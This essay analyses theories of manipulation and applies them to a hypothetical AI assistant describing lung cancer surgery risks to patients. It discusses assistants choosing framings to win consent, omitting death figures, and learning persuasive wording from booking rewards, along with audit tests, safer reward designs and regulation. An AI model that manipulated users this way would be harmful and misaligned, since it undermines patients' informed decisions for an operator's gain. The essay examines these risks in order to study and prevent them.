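### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. Beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what is most relevant to the choice. In a standard example, Iago provokes unfounded jealousy in Othello.

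This account can explain how someone can be manipulated with a true statement. If a patient is already terrified of anaesthesia, an assistant trying to put them off surgery could keep mentioning the 10% who die. The patient's belief about the risk would be accurate, but they might stop thinking about their chances of being alive in five years. Carroll and colleagues give a similar example, in which someone who does not want you to board a plane tells you about real recent crashes.

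Noggle judges whether influence is manipulative by the influencer's own standards. On his view, a surgeon who sincerely overestimates a danger and frightens the patient accordingly is mistaken but not manipulative. Other philosophers use an objective standard, which would count the warning as manipulation if the fear was excessive. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers Noggle's approach the most significant recent effort to clarify the concept.

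Pressure is the main counterexample. Someone who gives in because a friend will sulk may be right that the friend will sulk, so they need not have any faulty belief or emotion. Noggle's later theory (2025) adds another kind of mistake, in which people act against their own better judgement. A parent who buys the phone while thinking it unwise makes this mistake, but one who decides that a quiet evening is worth buying the phone for does not, even though both were nagged into it.

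### Indifference to reasons

The philosopher Moti Gorin describes manipulation as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", and says that it need not bypass or subvert anyone's rationality.

Suppose an assistant's operator earns a commission on each surgery. The assistant's records show that a certain patient responds well to sound arguments, so it gives the patient a complete and accurate argument for surgery. If the records had shown that flattery worked better, it would have flattered the patient instead. The patient has reasoned well from true beliefs, but the assistant used a sound argument only to get agreement. This is arguably manipulation, although some people will doubt it because the patient received everything an honest adviser would have provided. The patient received it by luck, and would have had no way to tell if the assistant had chosen differently.

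*(Online) Manipulation* (Klenk, 2022) argues that manipulation is sometimes hidden but always careless, meaning that the influencer does not care whether the method reveals reasons to the person. This covers nagging, hidden framing, and sound arguments chosen for their effect. Klenk's later post, *Rethinking Manipulation*, replaces "carelessness" with "indifference", because a manipulator may plan with great care. His example is people who share fake news to show which group they belong to. Unlike liars, who want others to believe something false, these people may not care whether the news is true.

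Indifference is so common that Klenk's account may count too much as manipulation. Someone who chooses a suit for an interview probably does not ask whether the suit gives the employer a reason to hire them. Klenk could accept that this is mild, harmless manipulation, but then knowing that something is manipulation would no longer help much in judging whether it is wrong.

The account applies closely to persuasion profiles. Kaptein and Eckles warned that such a profile separates the means of persuasion from its end, so a hospital and a lender could use the same one. It records which appeals work, but not whether they give the user a good reason. A system that chooses messages using only such a profile is therefore indifferent in Klenk's sense, even when the end is good. Designers could avoid this by adding a requirement, such as allowing the system to mention a surgeon's recommendation only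 if the surgeon has examined the patient.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Philosophers mostly have human manipulators in mind. Carroll and colleagues consider AI systems that learn to manipulate without their designers wanting it, and describe four dimensions that a definition of manipulation by such systems could include.

| Dimension | Meaning | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Influencing the user increases the system's reward in training | A system can have an incentive without acting on it |
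| Intent | The system behaves as if it planned the influence to serve an objective | Researchers have no agreed way to measure this |
| Covertness | The user is unaware of how the system is trying to change them | It is unclear how much the user has to know |
| Harm | The influence leaves the user worse off | Someone has to choose a baseline and decide what counts as worse |

Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a diagram of cause and effect from the system's actions to its reward. If the clinic rewards its assistant for bookings, the path is

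wording → patient's decision → booking → reward

The path runs through the patient's decision, so the assistant has an incentive to influence that decision. If the clinic instead rewards the assistant when patients correctly answer questions about the risks, the path is

wording → patient's understanding → correct answers → reward

This path does not run through the decision, so the assistant gains nothing by changing the decision. In practice, the right diagram can be hard to draw, because a patient's beliefs and preferences are not neatly separate and a system may not represent them as people do.

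Researchers can describe a system's intent without assuming that it has a mind. One approach, which Carroll and colleagues take from earlier work on agents, is to change how the system's actions affect the world and see whether its behaviour adapts. Suppose simulated patients are changed so that they agree more often after reading that 10% die. If the assistant switches to that wording after further training, it was choosing its wording to get agreement. A definition of manipulation that left out intent would include some accidents, such as a harmful message that a bandit algorithm selected at random while exploring.

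Covertness is hard to measure by asking users what they noticed. They may misunderstand how the system works, and asking whether it changed their behaviour can encourage them to say yes.

Harm is difficult to judge because people's views change anyway, often for the better. Some researchers avoid judging which changes are harmful by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues point out that a tutoring system would then count as manipulative for ordering its exercises to help students learn mathematics. A student can also ask for that influence, which makes it hard to see as manipulation.

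### Rational persuasion and manipulation

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines rational persuasion and manipulation in terms that developers can apply to a model's output. An output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to convince people by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it is likely to convince them by misrepresenting information or exploiting their biases and mental shortcuts, in ways likely to damage their ability to decide for themselves or to decide well.

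They also distinguish between harm from the process of persuasion and harm from its outcome. Rational persuasion can have terrible results, as when someone follows good advice to serve a child a nutritious meal without knowing the child is allergic to an ingredient. Manipulation harms a person's decision-making even when it leads to a good result. Focusing on the process lets a developer act without predicting how advice will turn out for each user. Encouragement to count calories, for example, may help one person reach a healthy weight but endanger another who is underweight.

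El-Sayed and colleagues see little inherent harm in tailoring a message to the listener. To persuade someone to travel by train, an assistant might mention the speed to a person in a hurry and the lower emissions to a person worried about the climate. Rational persuasion can even require it, because an argument too technical for the listener to follow gives them no usable reason. But tailoring also makes manipulation more effective, for example by directing frightening messages at an anxious person.

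They admit that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. A fitness coach may cite good evidence about exercise and shame the client about their body in the same conversation. Gorin's point raises a different problem. In the commission example, the assistant's argument for surgery is complete and accurate, so it counts as rational persuasion by their definition. Nothing in the argument would show that the assistant chose it only because it worked on this patient.

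### Four versions of the operation example

The accounts lead to different answers depending on why the patient's assistant writes what it does. In one version, it writes "90% survive" because a susceptibility model predicts that the patient will agree to surgery after reading it. In another, it uses the same words because similar patients answer questions about their risk more accurately after reading that wording.

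In a third version, the assistant reports that 34 out of 100 lung cancer patients who have surgery are alive after five years, compared with 22 out of 100 who have radiation. It leaves out that 10 die during or soon after surgery and none during radiation, because the designers want patients to choose surgery.

In the last version, the assistant writes "90% survive" because training on bookings made this wording more likely with such patients. Nobody planned it, and the assistant has no intentions of its own.

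The table shows whether each version is manipulation. "Loose reading" means that any non-rational influence counts as bypassing reason.

| Version | Bypassing reason | Hidden influence | Faulty mental state | Indifference | El-Sayed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording chosen for agreement | On a loose reading | Yes | Depends on the designers' view | Yes | If it worsens the decision |
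| Wording chosen for understanding | On a loose reading | No | No | No | If it worsens the decision |
| Selective facts | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wording learned from bookings | On a loose reading | No | No | Probably | If it worsens the decision |

The patient reads the same two words in three of these versions. An account based only on the effect on the patient must therefore treat all three alike, while the other accounts also depend on why the patient received those words. The sentence is identical whether it was chosen to get the patient to agree or to help the patient understand, so someone who has only a transcript can't tell from the sentence which was intended.

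Choosing the wording that the patient will understand best is the least controversial version. The patient does not know about the selection here either, but Susser and colleagues distinguish between exploiting a weakness in someone's decision-making and correcting it. However, if survival figures are both the clearest and the most attractive description, an assistant that aims only to help the patient understand will also make the patient more likely to agree to surgery.

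When an assistant chooses its wording to get a patient to agree to surgery, it is unclear whether Noggle's account counts this as manipulation. The designer may sincerely believe that surgery is best and that the patient ought to focus on surviving. In that case, the designer is not trying to make the patient's attention fall short of any standard the designer accepts. On Klenk's account, sincerity about the surgery does not rule out manipulation, because the designer still chose the wording to produce a particular answer.

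A strict definition of manipulation as bypassing reason misses cases like the selective facts. The patient can reason perfectly about 34 and 22 and still be misled, because a relevant figure was left out. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor also influenced a perfectly rational judge through the choice of evidence, although the judge, unlike the patient, knew the rule behind the reports.

The accounts disagree most about the wording learned from bookings. Susser and colleagues require the influence to be intentional, and Noggle requires an attempt. One response is to look for the intention in the company. Carroll and colleagues cite the philosopher Marcia Baron's view that a manipulator needs only to intend some aim and be reckless about how to achieve it. This would fit a company that rewarded bookings and did not check what the assistant learned. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation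 Without Intention* instead considers any influence that is not accidental. Training made the wording more likely because the wording produced bookings, so its influence was not accidental, even though nobody intended it.

### Whether some frame is unavoidable

An operator could defend choosing the wording for agreement by pointing out that every wording influences someone. The argument can be set out as follows:

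1. The assistant has to describe the risk in some words.
2. Whatever true description it uses, some patients would have chosen differently after another true description.
3. Nobody does wrong merely by doing something unavoidable.
4. So it is not wrong to use one frame for everyone, even though it sways some patients.
5. An assistant that chooses a frame for each patient also gives each of them one true description.
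6. So choosing the frame for the individual is no worse than choosing it for everyone.

The first four steps resemble a common defence of nudges, which steer people by changing how a choice is presented, without removing options. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who introduced the idea, argue that people who design choices cannot avoid influencing what others choose, and might as well do so for good. For instance, a doctor has to give a survival rate or a mortality rate, or decide which to give first.

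The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the example of a crowded subway car. Jones will inevitably bump into other passengers, but this does not entitle him to bump a job rival out of the door to make the rival late for an interview. The example shows that even when an influence is unavoidable, aiming it at someone can be unacceptable. It does not show that choosing a frame is as bad as pushing someone off a train. Step 3 excuses only the influence that the assistant cannot avoid, and the assistant can avoid consulting a susceptibility model.

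The step from 5 to 6 also leaves out how the frame was selected. The lung cancer results could come from very different populations. Suppose that 44% of people choose surgery only after seeing survival figures, 18% only after seeing mortality figures, and 38% after seeing either. Using one frame for everyone would push some people towards surgery and others away from it. A system that could predict each person's response could get 100% of them to choose surgery by picking the wording for each person.

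In the other population, the wording affects only 26% of people, always in the same direction. Choosing a frame for each person could achieve at most 82% there, the same as using survival figures for everyone. Whether individual choice has a larger effect therefore depends on how much people differ, and real systems predict those differences poorly. But an operator who says that tailoring is harmless because it changes little is no longer relying on the argument that some frame is unavoidable.

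A frame that everyone sees is also easier to criticise. Doctors can read the clinic's leaflet and complain that it plays down the danger. If every patient receives a different version, nobody may notice that the wording always favours surgery, even if each version is accurate.

The simplest reply is that the assistant doesn't have to choose one frame. It can write that 90 out of 100 patients survive and 10 die. One outcome still has to come first, but the assistant can use a fixed or random order that doesn't depend on what it knows about the patient's susceptibility. The order's remaining influence is then much more like the accidental bumping on the subway.

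Showing both frames does not solve the problem of selective facts. No answer can include everything about an operation, and knowing the patient can help the assistant choose what to include. The argument does show that influence alone does not make an answer manipulative. A defensible selection is based on what matters to the patient's decision, including facts that may lead the patient to refuse.

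### Practical tests

People can judge an assistant without first settling on a definition of manipulation. The philosopher Anne Barnhill argues that in applied ethics it is often more useful to identify the feature of an influence that people object to, and ask whether influence of that sort is a problem. Four tests do this for different features.

#### Whether the method would work if disclosed

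Suppose the assistant told the patient, "I'm giving you survival figures because they make you more likely to agree." Many patients would become suspicious. If it said, "I'm using whole numbers because you told me percentages confuse you," the explanation would be just as useful as before. A method that depends on the patient not knowing about it is covert in Susser and colleagues' sense. Kaptein and Eckles observe that profiling systems generally work less well when they disclose what they are doing, which suggests that many are covert in this way.

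Passing the test is less reassuring, because nagging works even when people notice it. In the e-book experiment, too, a warning and "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the share of people who chose a sponsored book. Susser and colleagues say that telling people they are targets is not enough to neutralise manipulation, because they also need to know who is influencing them, how and why. Telling users that answers "may be personalised" would therefore be a poor way to run the test.

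#### Whether the user would endorse it

A patient who has put off an operation for years might ask an assistant to push them. Sending the same messages without that consent would be very different. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users of recommender systems how they would like to be influenced and, afterwards, whether they approve of the change.

A user's approval afterwards is weak evidence that the influence was acceptable, because the influence may have produced the approval. A patient who has had surgery has good reason to want to believe it was the right decision. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, at least three-quarters of participants described the manipulative advisers as helpful. It is better to ask users in advance whether they accept both the goal and the method. Someone who agrees to daily reminders has not agreed to reminders timed for when they are frightened. Companies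 may have a financial interest in ignoring the answer.

#### Whether the choice survives the other frame

Before the patient commits to surgery, the assistant can show them the alternative wording and ask whether they would still make the same decision. This applies Tversky and Kahneman's rule of invariance to one person. If the patient changes their mind, the decision depended on the description, and they probably need more time or a better explanation.

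Patients can easily pass the test for the wrong reason, since they may repeat their first answer to be consistent. A clinic can partly check for this by choosing at random which wording patients see first. If patients who have seen both wordings still agree more often when they saw the survival wording first, the second wording did not undo the effect of the first. The test detects susceptibility whether or not the assistant exploited it. A patient could fail even if a coin toss had decided the wording, so failing does not show that anyone manipulated them.

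#### What the selection rule rewards

The clinic could have its assistant choose the message m that gives the highest value of either

P(patient agrees to surgery | m, x)

or

P(patient correctly answers questions about the risks | m, x)

where x stands for what the assistant knows about the patient. Both rules tailor the message, and both may select "90% survive" for the same person. To tell them apart, an auditor can reverse the operator's interest, so that the clinic now wants patients to choose radiation, and keep everything else the same. A rule that rewards a particular answer will switch to whatever wording discourages surgery. A rule that rewards understanding will leave the wording unchanged.

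This test works for a system with no intentions, and it also detects a sound argument chosen only because it would persuade. Its main disadvantage is that the auditor must be able to read the rule, or at least run the assistant with a different goal. A model trained on user ratings may have no explicit rule to read, and its training rewards approval, which is different from both agreement to surgery and understanding.

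The questions used to measure understanding also need checking. If the clinic asks patients only about survival after five years, an assistant can earn a perfect score without mentioning the 10% who die during or soon after surgery. The questions should cover every outcome that could reasonably change the patient's decision, including those that count against the treatment the clinic prefers to sell.

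## Using a susceptibility model to help users understand

An assistant that can predict which wording would sway a patient can also use that prediction to keep the wording from determining the patient's decision. It needs the same estimates as a system that pushes patients towards surgery, but its designers reward it for a different outcome. The table lists four such uses.

| Use | What the system must know | How to measure success |
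|---|---|---|
| Show both frames to a patient whose choice depends on the frame | How far the patient's choice would differ between the two wordings | The patient makes the same choice whichever wording comes first |
| Give frequencies, such as 10 in 100, to a patient who struggles with percentages | Which format this patient understands | The patient correctly answers questions about every important outcome |
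| Slow down a decision made in distress | Whether the patient is distressed now, and whether the decision can safely wait | The patient stands by the decision when calmer, and the delay does no harm |
| Warn of a pressure tactic that has worked on the patient before | Whether the tactic changed the earlier decision | The patient turns down more bad offers without turning down more good ones |

A single question can show whether a patient understands a format. It is much harder to tell whether a tactic has worked on the patient before, because the patient might have agreed without it. Warnings can also fail, as they seem to have in the e-book experiment.

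A pause is not neutral either, since a patient who is still waiting has not agreed to anything. A clinic could test pauses by assigning them at random to patients who can safely wait, then asking everyone a week later whether they would decide the same way. Another option is to change the order of the information. *Seeing Your Stories* describes PROACT, a tool for men choosing between surgery and conservative treatment for prostate cancer. It first shows the one-year survival rate to "calm down" the patient, then death rates after one, five and ten years, and finally a summary page to take home. Showing the good news first is itself a form of framing, but the patient leaves with all the figures.

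The easiest way to understand a risk may be the wrong way to present it to a frightened person. An icon array shows a risk as rows of small figures, with some highlighted. Participants in *Too Worried to Judge* found icon arrays easier to understand than frequencies, but the arrays also had a stronger emotional effect.

### What happens when people see both frames

Several experiments found that people who saw both a positive and a negative frame did not choose somewhere between those who saw only one or the other. In *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, people who saw both survival and death figures were more inclined to choose surgery than those who saw only deaths, and so were people who saw only survival. *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, a systematic review, includes a trial with a similar pattern, in which people who read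 a negative description of a more toxic but more effective treatment found it less desirable than people who read a positive or mixed one.

Perneger and Agoritsas found the reverse in a study summarised in I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit; doctors just as prone as patients* (2011). Doctors and patients judged a new treatment after seeing survival rates, death rates, the relative reduction in deaths, or all three. Those who saw all three judged it much as those who saw only death rates did. Compared with seeing all three, seeing only survival rates cut the odds of a more favourable judgement by 55%, while seeing only the relative reduction made those odds 4.4 times as high.

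Showing both frames therefore does not produce a neutral midpoint. It does give people all the figures, which is a good reason to prefer it, but a clinic should still vary the order and check whether it matters.

The second frame does not seem to make the figures much harder to understand. Armstrong, Schwartz and colleagues (2002), in *Effect of Framing as Gain versus Loss on Understanding*, showed graphs of survival over time, graphs of deaths over time, or both to 451 people waiting for jury duty in Philadelphia. People who saw both graphs or only survival were more accurate than those who saw only deaths. The evidence on icon arrays is less clear. Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025), in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, describe one experiment in which people answered questions better when the array highlighted only survival, and a follow-up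 that found no significant difference.

Some framing effects may be misunderstandings that clearer wording would fix for everyone. Macchi and Zulato, in *Numbers do not add up!*, suspected that the lung cancer results arose because the death figures were misleading. Of 100 surgery patients, 10 die during the operation or its aftermath, 32 within a year and 66 within five years, and each number includes the one before. A reader who took them for separate groups would count 108 deaths among 100 patients.

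### Number formats and numeracy

Peters and Levin found that less numerate people show larger framing effects, so an assistant might try giving them frequencies instead of percentages. Whether this helps depends on the kind of frequency. In *What are natural frequencies?*, Gigerenzer (2011) cites a review from that year, which concluded that people understood natural frequencies better than probabilities, and a journal article, which concluded that natural frequencies were not the best format for presenting a treatment's benefits and harms. He attributes the contradiction to different definitions of "natural frequencies".

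In the strict sense, natural frequencies break one group of people down step by step. Suppose that 1% of people have a disease, and that a test is positive for 90% of those who have it and 9% of those who don't. Few people can work out from these percentages what a positive result means. Out of 1,000 people, however, 10 have the disease and 9 of them test positive, while about 89 of the other 990 also test positive. Only 9 of the 98 people with a positive result are ill. Natural frequencies improve performance on problems like this, according to McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*

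A statement such as "10 in 100 patients die" gives a single risk, and readers don't have to calculate anything. For such statements, the choice between frequencies and percentages seems to matter little. NEJM Clinician reports a trial in which nearly 3,000 American adults read about drugs in one of five number formats and answered 18 questions, with average scores between 13 and 14. Two randomised trials in *Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries* found that neither frequencies nor positive wording changed how well readers understood summaries of medical research. Ancker and colleagues found the evidence on recall too inconsistent to favour any format.

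Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) found strong evidence in *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* that risks seem larger when written as "1 in 10" than as "10 in 100" or "10%". An assistant that changed an operation's risk from "10% die" to "1 in 10 die" to help a patient understand it would also make the operation seem more dangerous.

There is stronger evidence for pictures. *Evidence-based risk communication*, a review of 91 studies, found that icon arrays and bar graphs improved understanding, and *Beyond Fracture Probability* (2026) reports that adding icon arrays to numbers helps even people with very low numeracy. However, *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* cautions that people differ in how well they read graphs, so knowing the user could help in choosing a format. It could also help in choosing between numerical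 formats. In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* (2025), a format based on odds helped medical professionals who did not benefit from natural frequencies.

Timing can matter as much as format. The CDC, the American public health agency, describes a study in which people understood treatment risks better when they saw the choices one at a time instead of all at once. Seeing them one at a time led highly numerate women to choose chemotherapy less often when the risk of recurrence was low, and made less numerate women more sensitive to how much a treatment reduced their risk.

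No format for communicating risk works for everyone. *Exploring health literacy and preferences for risk communication among medical oncology patients* found that between 61% and 65% of patients understood frequencies with small denominators, such as 1 in 5, and just under a third did not. An assistant therefore has to check whether the patient has understood, even when it has chosen the format well.

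### Trials of tailored health messages

Health researchers tailored letters and leaflets to individuals long before language models could write them. A 2007 meta-analysis by Noar and colleagues found that tailored print materials were slightly better than comparison conditions at changing health behaviour. *A Scoping Review of Tailored Self-management Interventions among Adults* reports that the size of the benefit varied with the number of contacts, the kind of tailoring, the population and what the comparison group received.

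Later meta-analyses also found modest benefits. Krebs, Prochaska and Rossi (2010) combined 88 studies of computer-tailored messages with 106,243 participants. *Addressing Cancer Screening Disparities in Little Haiti, Miami, USA* reports that 56% of women who received tailored messages had regular mammograms, compared with 50% in the control groups. For smoking, *How lay health workers tailor in effective health behaviour change interventions* cites a review in which tailored materials raised the success rate by 28%. But the comparison groups included people who had received no materials, so part of that gain may come from receiving any advice.

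It is also unclear what to tailor. The 24 studies in *Effectiveness of Computer-Tailored Health Communication in Increasing Physical Activity* (2023) drew on 22 theories and models of behaviour change, and using the most popular one made no significant difference.

These results are closer to a consent reward than to an understanding reward, because a woman who has a mammogram counts as a success whether or not she knows what it can and cannot detect.

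*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe et al., 2026) shows that explanations can be persuasive without leading to good decisions. In the experiment, 320 people made judgments such as whether a student had passed a course. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. Some saw only the prediction, while others also read a neutral, a persuasive or an extremely persuasive explanation.

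The explanations made people follow the model more often, whether it was right or wrong, and did not make them significantly more accurate. Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive explanations made it harder to tell good predictions from bad ones. The explanations did not adapt to the reader, so the experiment does not test whether tailoring them improves comprehension. Testing that would require randomly assigning people to explanations that adjust to their mistakes or to equally good fixed ones, then checking what they understand.

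### Two rewards for the same patient

Suppose the clinic's assistant has three ways to describe the operation, and its model predicts how patients like this one would respond to each. After the patient decides, the assistant gives the figures again in the other wording, or in reverse order if it first gave both wordings, and asks whether the decision stands. The figures in this example are invented.

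| Message | Agrees to surgery | Recalls both outcomes and keeps the same choice |
|---|---|---|
| "90% survive" | 80% | 45% |
| "10% die" | 55% | 50% |
| "Of 100 patients, 90 survive and 10 die" | 68% | 75% |

If the clinic rewards a system for consent, the system picks "90% survive". If the clinic rewards it for recall and a stable choice, it picks the third message, although 12 percentage points fewer patients agree after reading that one. Both systems estimate susceptibility at 25 points (80% − 55%). The first uses the estimate to select the more effective frame, while the second uses it to decide that this patient should see both frames.

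The consent reward does not measure whether patients understood what they consented to. I.M. Matters (2008) describes a study by Halvorsen in which between 69% and 93% of patients consented to a treatment, depending on how researchers presented its benefit. The 93% rate was among patients given the "number needed to treat", which is how many people must receive a treatment for one to benefit. But *A randomized comparison of patients' understanding of number needed to treat* found that patients often misinterpret this number. A system that learned only from consent could therefore choose a format because patients misunderstand it.

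The understanding reward has weaknesses too. If a treatment lowers the risk of death from 10% to 5%, the absolute reduction is 5 percentage points and the relative reduction is 50%. In the same trial, patients interpreted relative reductions best if they also knew the starting risk, but relative reductions also produced by far the most favourable judgements in Perneger and Agoritsas's study. The review of 91 studies favoured absolute reductions for accuracy, so the format an understanding reward selects may depend on the questions the clinic asks.

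Pressure can also produce a stable choice, because a patient who feels unable to refuse will give the same answer under any wording. Suppose the designers add a fourth message, which gives both figures and says that the surgeon will be disappointed if the patient refuses. If 88% of patients agree and 78% recall the figures and stick to their choice, this message will score highest on both rewards.

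Comparing the decision with what the patient wants would catch some of these cases. *Making the "Right" Health Care Decisions* says shared decision making aims to help patients choose what fits their values. In the lung cancer figures, more patients are alive after one year with radiation (77 against 68), but more are alive after five years with surgery (34 against 22). If a patient's main wish is to be at a daughter's wedding next year, agreeing to surgery is a warning sign, even if the patient recalls the figures perfectly. The assistant has to ask about priorities before it describes the options, because its description could influence the answer.

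### Paternalism

A patient who asks for the survival rate may want only that. An assistant that adds the death rate, or suggests sleeping on the decision, is imposing its designers' idea of how people ought to decide. The usual reply is that accurate information takes away none of the patient's options and can be ignored. This reply justifies adding information better than it justifies suggesting a pause, because a patient who is afraid of a dangerous operation is not making a mistake and may already have thought about it for months.

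Designers can at least make sure that the assistant's suggestions to pause do not favour one answer. An assistant that suggests waiting only to patients who refuse surgery is promoting surgery. To check for this, the clinic can compare how often the assistant suggests a pause to patients who have agreed to surgery and to equally distressed patients who have refused it.

Some people also prefer to leave the decision to someone else. According to *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health*, people with low numeracy are less willing to take part in decisions about their health. An assistant should not force them to study the figures, but if bad explanations put them off, it can reasonably offer a clearer one first.

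### Worse answers for users judged less able

An assistant that simplifies its answers may also leave out information, and it may misjudge which users need simpler answers. Chen and colleagues' chatbot left out direct flights when they set the user's status to low, and Zaman and Garimella found that wrong guesses about users followed stereotypes.

Even a fairly accurate system would misjudge many people. Suppose 30 of 100 patients have low numeracy, and a system classifies 80% of each group correctly. It will flag 24 patients with low numeracy and 14 without, so more than a third of those it flags don't need the simpler answer. If that answer omits the five-year survival rate, all 38 won't see a fact that could change their decision.

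The remedy is to vary the presentation but not the facts. The clinic can list the outcomes that every patient must learn about, then check whether the assistant covers them equally often for different groups. It can also have the assistant simplify an explanation in response to a mistake the patient has just made, instead of the patient's age, education or spelling.

A plain explanation may help everyone anyway. *Addressing health literacy in patient decision aids* describes a prostate cancer aid that raised knowledge by 2.05 points out of 10 among patients with inadequate health literacy and by 1.27 points among those with adequate literacy. Both groups seem to have benefited, though the study only compared patients before and after using the aid and did not report whether the groups' gains differed significantly.

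### Privacy and misuse

The four uses need very different amounts of personal information. Asking whether the patient has understood a figure requires no stored record. Detecting distress requires the assistant to interpret the current conversation, or the patient's heart rate if they share it. Warning patients about a tactic that worked on them before requires a history of their weak moments, which many would not want a clinic to keep.

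That history would also be useful to a manipulator. Jiang and colleagues made an assistant exploit customers' difficulties more with only a short addition to its instructions. An operator with a stored susceptibility model could change the system's reward from users' understanding to their consent and still use every estimate in the model.

Deciding whether to show both frames requires the size of the patient's framing effect but not its direction, so the clinic could store only "show both" and delete the rest. This would protect the patient a little, but anyone who obtained the record would still learn that wording sways this patient, and could guess that survival figures make surgery more attractive. A record of which pressure tactics worked on a user cannot be made safe this way, because the warning depends on that information. An assistant can avoid keeping such a record by pointing out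 pressure to every user whenever it appears.

### Giving everyone both frames

The clinic could tell every patient that 90 out of 100 survive and 10 die, without using a susceptibility model. This requires no personal data and leaves nothing for an operator to exploit. It also protects patients whom a system would miss if it showed both frames only when it predicted a large effect. A small average effect can hide people who respond in opposite ways, as with the lung cancer figures.

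Describing a risk in more than one way makes the answer longer, and more figures can confuse people. In the trial that included the number needed to treat, researchers also asked patients to calculate a drug's effect on their risk. Only 7% of those given a combination of formats succeeded, compared with 21% of those given the relative reduction and 17% of those given the absolute reduction. Those formats are harder to combine than two numbers that add up to 100, but the result is still a reason not to give every patient every possible description.

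A clinic can avoid this by giving everyone both numbers, asking one or two questions, and offering a picture or another explanation to those who answer wrongly. The assistant then adapts to what the patient misunderstood and doesn't have to predict what would persuade them. Teaching people statistics is a slower alternative. *Training in statistical analysis reduces the framing effect among medical students* reports that training reduced several framing effects among students and residents in Argentina, but the effect of describing a single feature positively or negatively remained one of the hardest to counter.

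Some frames can't be balanced by adding a matching number. In *Effects of Patient Portal Message Framing on Treatment Preferences and Expectations* (2026), American adults read one of three messages about the same knee scan. Those who read a message describing the tear as damage were more likely to want invasive treatment than those who read a neutral message or one that called it degenerative. An assistant could use the neutral wording for everyone, without knowing which patients the word "damage" would frighten.

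## Disclosure, user control, law and developers' rules

Clinics are not obliged to show every patient both frames, and an operator that earns more from one answer has a reason not to. Labels, user settings, laws and developers' own rules can restrain such an operator, but they apply to different parts of the system. A label gives the user information about a message the system has already chosen, while a setting limits the signals the system can use. Most laws cover those signals or the resulting harm, and few cover the estimate of the user's susceptibility or the rule for choosing a message based on it.

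### Labels and warnings

A label helps only people who see it. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that worked product recommendations into its answers and tested it on 179 people in the United States. A language model used each user's messages to write a profile of their demographics, interests and personality. The system matched the conversation to one of 576 topics, picked one of ten products at random, and prompted the chatbot to mention it subtly.

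Some participants used a chatbot without advertising, some used one with unlabelled advertising, and some used one that showed a blue "Sponsored" link in the corner of each answer containing an advertisement. Clicking the link opened a window that explained the advertising and could show the user's profile.

About half of the people shown the label noticed no advertising, and only three or four clicked on the label. In the groups with advertising, between 67% and 88% noticed products or brands, but many took them for ordinary suggestions. Several people asked the chatbot to remove or explain the advertisements, so a control inside the conversation might reach more users than a link beside it.

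Participants rated answers with unlabelled advertising as more credible and helpful than answers without advertising. When the advertising was labelled, they found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive. An operator therefore has a commercial reason to make the label easy to miss. The experiment tested only one small label, though, and measured opinions rather than purchases. Every advertisement was targeted, so the results don't show whether the profile made any difference.

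People can also notice an attempt at influence without resisting it. In a 2003 meta-analysis, the psychologists Wendy Wood and Jeffrey Quinn found that people warned about a persuasive message generally resisted it more after receiving it. But before the message arrived, a warning could move people towards the message's position, perhaps because they did not want to look gullible later.

Warnings about AI have been less effective. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which people remained open to influence from messages labelled as AI-generated or potentially biased. One possible reason is that readers cannot tell from the label "AI-generated" what to discount. A patient who learns that the assistant's operator earns a commission on surgery can be wary of arguments for surgery. However, the "Sponsored" labels in the e-book experiment made no significant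 difference.

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Companies that use AI to infer emotions from biometric data must also tell the people concerned. This second rule would cover a commercial version of the chatbot that secretly read heart rate and pupil size, but not a chatbot that inferred the same distress from what the user typed, because ordinary text is not biometric data.

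### Viewing, correcting and switching off a profile

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people in the EU can ask a company for the personal data it holds about them, have errors corrected and, in many cases, have the data deleted. Inferences about an identifiable person count as personal data, so these rights cover a stored persuasion profile.

Correcting such a profile is harder than obtaining it. A patient can see that "aged 70" is wrong, but can't check an entry like "authority: +3 points". The fitness emails that people expected to motivate them most did badly in the field, which suggests that users would correct their own profiles poorly. Deleting the profile makes more sense, since the user doesn't need to know the right value.

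A pattern inside a trained model is not stored as an entry that users can view or delete. Chen and colleagues' dashboard displayed four attributes that a chatbot seemed to infer about the user, but not how the user would respond to different wordings. Even stored information can be hard to find. ChatGPT users can read and delete saved memories in a list, but since April 2025 the chatbot has also been able to draw on past conversations that do not appear there.

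Another option is a mode without personalisation. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, requires the largest platforms and search engines to offer at least one recommendation system that does not use profiling. An assistant could offer something similar by ignoring its memories and stored profiles. But this would probably leave most of the assistant's influence intact, since personal information added little to persuasion in the study of nearly 77,000 people.

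A stricter mode would prevent the assistant from adapting its arguments within the conversation. An auditor could check this by comparing the replies to paired messages, where the user mentions being frightened in only one. But the same restriction could stop the assistant from mentioning recovery time to a patient who wants to be back at work by spring. Users would lose some useful answers in return for protection from a risk they can't see.

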